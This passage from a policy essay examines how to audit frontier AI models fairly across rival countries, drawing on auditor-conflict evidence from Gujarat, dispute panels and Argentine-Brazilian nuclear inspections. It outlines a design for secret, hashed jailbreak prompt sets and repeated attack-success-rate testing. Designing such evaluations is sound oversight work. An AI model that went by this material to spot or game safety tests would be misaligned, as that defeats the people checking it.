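The bill would create a new conflict, though, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict, the bill would require auditors to prove their independence from the AI industry, certify that they have no conflicts, and report any limits on their access. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified were found to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, expects competition among licensed auditors to improve their methods, but competition could also reward leniency. Few companies are large enough to need one of these auditors, so each auditor might have only a few clients. An auditor with three clients paying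 equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left.

The Commerce Secretary would remain powerful, with authority to appoint the Under Secretary and, according to BillTrack50, to suspend a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's standard also leaves room for economic interests, because a developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore openly pass firm A partly because its model is good for business. Congress is entitled to choose that trade-off for Americans, but other countries would have no reason to accept it as a test of whether firm A kept a promise about safeguards.

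Senators were negotiating their own bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block a dangerous model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A right of appeal would be an improvement on the 2026 dispute over Fable, but this one would protect only a company whose model the government has blocked. If officials wrongly cleared firm A, firm B's government would have nowhere to complain.

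#### The September accord

Six companies have already promised outside audits without any law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page White House accord that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed on September 29. It calls for four layers of control in each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
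2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

An external auditor does not answer to a minister, so this arrangement avoids the promotion mandate, but it leaves nearly everything else with the company. The auditor checks whether the company's own controls work, not whether they are strict enough, and reports to the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government.

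### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor. Gujarat requires a yearly private audit of factories that could pollute heavily. The regulator certifies the auditors, but the factories used to choose and pay them, much as developers would under the FRONTIER Act.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly placed about half in a new scheme and left the rest under the old one. In the new scheme:

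- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee
- technical staff measured the pollution again at a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. In the new scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both schemes at once reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people. Factories in the new scheme also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came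 from the worst polluters.

Because the researchers made four changes together, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. Still, it would be easy to copy all four changes. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, the Under Secretary could assign licensed auditors at random, and a second laboratory could retest a sample of their results. Congress could add these measures to the FRONTIER Act without giving up private auditors.

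The effect might be smaller in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas an AI auditor would deal repeatedly with the same handful of developers and might hope to work for one of them later. The experiment also didn't test national partiality, since Indian auditors were checking factories in India for an Indian regulator. An American auditor whom the government picks by lot and pays from a common fund no longer needs firm A's business, but might still favor American developers over foreign ones.

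### Taking the verdict away from national institutes

A rival state's main worry is the compliance finding, so the most useful change is to take that decision away from national institutes. The institutes would run the attack, record the results and report the number, and a panel from several countries would decide whether it shows a breach.

An honest institute could then no longer use different thresholds of certainty for firms A and B. The panel still could, but it would have to publish its decisions about both firms, so anyone could compare them.

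The split works only if the institutes report plain numbers, because an institute that reports "serious weaknesses" has already made part of the panel's decision. A standard form with fixed fields and a ban on adjectives would help prevent this.

#### Who may sit on the panel

The World Trade Organization tries to keep national interests out of its dispute panels, so citizens of the countries in a dispute normally can't sit on the panel that hears it. The International Court of Justice tries to balance those interests instead. A judge may hear a case involving the judge's own country, and a country in the case with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for that case.

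Balancing a panel with members who have opposing biases can make it slightly less accurate. Suppose a panel has five members who each reach the right answer 80% of the time, independently of each other. A majority is then right about 94% of the time. If two of them are replaced, one by a member who always votes for firm A and the other by a member who always votes against it, those two votes cancel and the other three members decide. The panel is then right about 90% of the time. This modest loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if both governments trust the panel more because each has a member on it.

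The loss is much greater if the two partisans make a deal, as the figure skating judges did. If each agrees to clear the other's firm, a guilty firm loses only when all three remaining members vote against it, which has a 51% chance of happening. Exclusion therefore seems the better rule for the panel. Members would not vote on a firm from their own country or on a direct rival of such a firm. CAISI would not vote on OpenAI or DeepSeek, since a finding against DeepSeek helps OpenAI.

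Which countries remain depends on how broadly the rule applies. If only countries with one of the strongest developers have to stand aside, the Network would lose the United States and Britain, the home of Google DeepMind. If any country with a developer of large models has to stand aside, it would also lose Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, leaving only Australia, Kenya and Singapore. China might then object to Australia, which is an American military ally. A workable panel would need members from countries outside the Network, and each rival should probably be able to strike a few names from the list, as lawyers do with jurors.

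### Inspectors from the other side

Argentina and Brazil took the opposite approach to nuclear inspections and let the interested parties inspect each other. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries ran nuclear programmes that outsiders couldn't fully inspect, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission, and the top staff jobs alternate between them.

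ABACC depends on every one of its inspectors having a conflict of interest. A Brazilian inspector has a good reason to look hard for missing Argentine uranium, but inventing a violation would be unwise because Argentine inspectors will soon visit Brazil. A clean report is also more convincing from a suspicious neighbour than from a friend.

Two countries that inspect each other could agree to be lax if both have something to hide. Argentina and Brazil therefore also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which draws its own conclusions. An American and a Chinese institute that checked each other's companies would need a similar third party.

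ABACC's record may make the method look better than it is. The two governments had become friendlier before they created ABACC, and their presidents had toured each other's secret plants in the late 1980s. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and compare the total with the records, but a model's willingness to help a hacker has no equivalent physical measure. Even with those advantages, Brazil argued with the international agency for months in 2004 because it had covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels to protect their design. They eventually agreed on a way to check the uranium without full sight of the machines.

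Mutual inspection seems better suited to measuring than to deciding, because a rival's hostility would simply bias its vote on the finding.

### Tests that nobody can adjust afterwards

All of this depends on test results that people with a stake in them can't easily manipulate. Firms can train for prompts that are public, and outsiders can't check prompts that stay secret. The organisers can avoid both problems by keeping the prompts secret until the test is over and then showing them to both governments.

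Suppose country A, country B and a group of neutral countries each write 1,000 prompts. Before any test, each publishes a digital fingerprint of its list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single prompt. When a case begins, a public lottery draws 100 prompts from each list. After the finding, every member government receives the 300 prompts and checks them against the fingerprints, and nobody uses those prompts again.

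Country A might leak its own 1,000 prompts to firm A. To catch this, the testers would report the results for the three batches separately. If the attack works 2% of the time on the other two batches and never on country A's, somebody should explain the difference, although it could be chance if only a few prompts work on the model.

A second institute should repeat each test, and both need to make many more than 300 attempts. A model doesn't answer the same way every time, so with 300 attempts each, one honest institute could easily count 6 successes and another 12 on the same model. If each makes 3,000 attempts by sending every prompt ten times, counts of 60 and 120 almost certainly mean that they did something differently.

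Graders should see the responses in random order and without the firms' names. The organisers should also test the graders, for example by slipping in copies of the same response with different firms' names attached. If a grader marks the response as harmful under firm B's name and harmless under firm A's, that reveals a bias the organisers would not have found by reading the logs.

#### Access as a duty

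These tests also require access to developers' models. Under an agreement, each country would pass a law requiring its own developers to let the inspectors test their models, and a government that failed to enforce the law would be in breach of the agreement. An evaluator would then have no reason to be lenient with firm A to keep access to its models.

Inspectors could easily test models already on sale through ordinary accounts. Unreleased models would be much harder to inspect because neither country is likely to send secret weights abroad. Inspectors would have to work in a sealed room at the developer's site or rely on sealed hardware.

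### Firms A and B in one complete case

In one possible arrangement for a model on the market, the member states have agreed on an annex that limits the attack success rate to 1% and counts partial answers as successes. A firm is in breach only if the whole 95% interval for its model's rate on the drawn prompts lies above 1%.

| Step | Who does it | How partiality could return |
|---|---|---|
| Open the case | A secretariat with staff from many countries, after a complaint or by lot | One bloc files most of its complaints against firm B |
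| Obtain the models | The secretariat, through ordinary customer accounts | A firm recognises the tester and supplies a more cautious version |
| Test both models | An institute drawn by lot from countries without a frontier developer | The institute's country depends on one side for trade or computing |
| Repeat the test | Country B's institute for firm A; country A's institute for firm B | The two institutes agree to go easy on each other |
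| Reply | Each firm and its government, within 14 days | The richer firm sends more lawyers and experts |
| Make the finding | Five panel members from neither country, drawn by lot | Governments put private pressure on members |
| Appeal | The firm, its government or the state that complained, to three new members | A government blocks appointments so that nobody can hear appeals |
| Impose consequences | The member states | Country A punishes firm B and only warns firm A |

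Both complaints arrive in March. The neutral institute sends the 300 prompts ten times each to firm A's model and firm B's model, and counts 60 successes against each, or 2%. Country B's institute repeats the test on firm A's model and counts 66, a difference that chance could easily explain. Country A's institute repeats it on firm B's model and counts 117, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

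The secretariat gives the saved responses, with names removed, to graders from two other countries. They find that country A's institute had counted general explanations of how hacking works as partial answers, which the annex doesn't allow. Without those, the institute's count falls to 58. Its graders may have been biased or may have misread the annex, but the secretariat doesn't need to work out which, because the regrading corrects the mistake before it reaches the panel as a fact about firm B.

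The panel now estimates about 2% for each firm. With 3,000 attempts, the interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 2.5%, which is entirely above the limit, so both firms are in breach. With only 300 attempts, the interval would have started below the limit, and the panel would have had to clear both firms. The narrower interval describes how the models respond to these 300 prompts and is much weaker evidence about other prompts, so the annex has to define the rule in terms of the prompts that the lottery draws.

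Firm A replies that it repaired the flaw a week after the test. Under the annex, a repair within 30 days reduces the penalty but doesn't change the finding, and the neutral institute retests the repaired model with fresh prompts. Firm B gets the same terms. Firm A then appeals, arguing that one panel member used to advise a competitor. Three new members hear the appeal, and nobody who took part in the testing or the first decision may advise them.

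An appeals body can stop working if a government blocks appointments to it. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. To prevent this, the annex could keep members in office until a successor takes office, or let the secretariat fill empty seats by lot.

The weakest point is the last row of the table. Even a careful finding against both firms would achieve little if country A banned firm B's model but only warned its own firm A. The states could agree on a scale of penalties in advance, but they would still have to impose those penalties on their own companies, and no panel could force a large country to do so.

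### What the separation would cost

The greatest drawback may be that companies become less candid. AISI was able to find many of the flaws it did because companies gave it access to confidential material and to versions of their models without safeguards. A company that expects its disclosures to become evidence will disclose only what the law requires. American legislators recognised this problem in the AI Security and Innovation Act. Under the Act, no American government could use information a developer gave the center as a basis for regulating the developer's related activity, and the center could publish the information only with the developer's consent.

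That clause would protect the partnership, but it could leave an inspector unable to prove a breach they know about. Aviation has a neater solution. American pilots report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration mostly agrees not to use the reports to punish pilots. An AI agreement could likewise let firm A keep working with its national institute while separate inspectors gather their own evidence. The partners would then keep some dangers to themselves for longer, and firm B's government would have to accept that CAISSI knows things about firm A that the panel doesn't.

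Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Governments can safely share most used prompts once the firms have repaired their models, but instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous, so outsiders would have to accept the results of those tests without seeing the questions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces joint research on methods for tests that have to stay confidential. Until such methods work on the largest models, it would be wise to begin an agreement with rules that inspectors can check from outside.

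Good testers are scarce, and this design needs many of them. A single case involves three institutes, extra graders and a technically competent secretariat. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most American government staff, and senior researchers five times that limit or more. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center hire at most 15 experts at higher rates. If the FRONTIER Act also created a market for private auditors, those auditors would recruit from the same small group. Neutral countries would find it hardest to recruit testers, and an institute that filled its posts with former employees of firm A would no longer look neutral to firm B.

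The design at least saves some effort by letting CAISI and AISI keep testing while excluding them from the verdict. Excluding them from testing too would waste much of the best equipment and experience, and the laboratories that replaced them might make more mistakes about both firms.

Finally, the process is slow. Two weeks for each round of testing, two for replies, three for the panel and a month for an appeal add up to about three months, so the developer could easily have replaced the model by the time of a finding. The annex could let inspectors extend an open case to the replacement model, and could let the panel order temporary limits when the first two tests agree. But a temporary limit on firm B's model would cost the firm sales even if the panel later cleared the model, so country A's institute would have an incentive to produce an alarming early result. Requiring the neutral institute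 to confirm that result before the panel imposes a limit would add two weeks.
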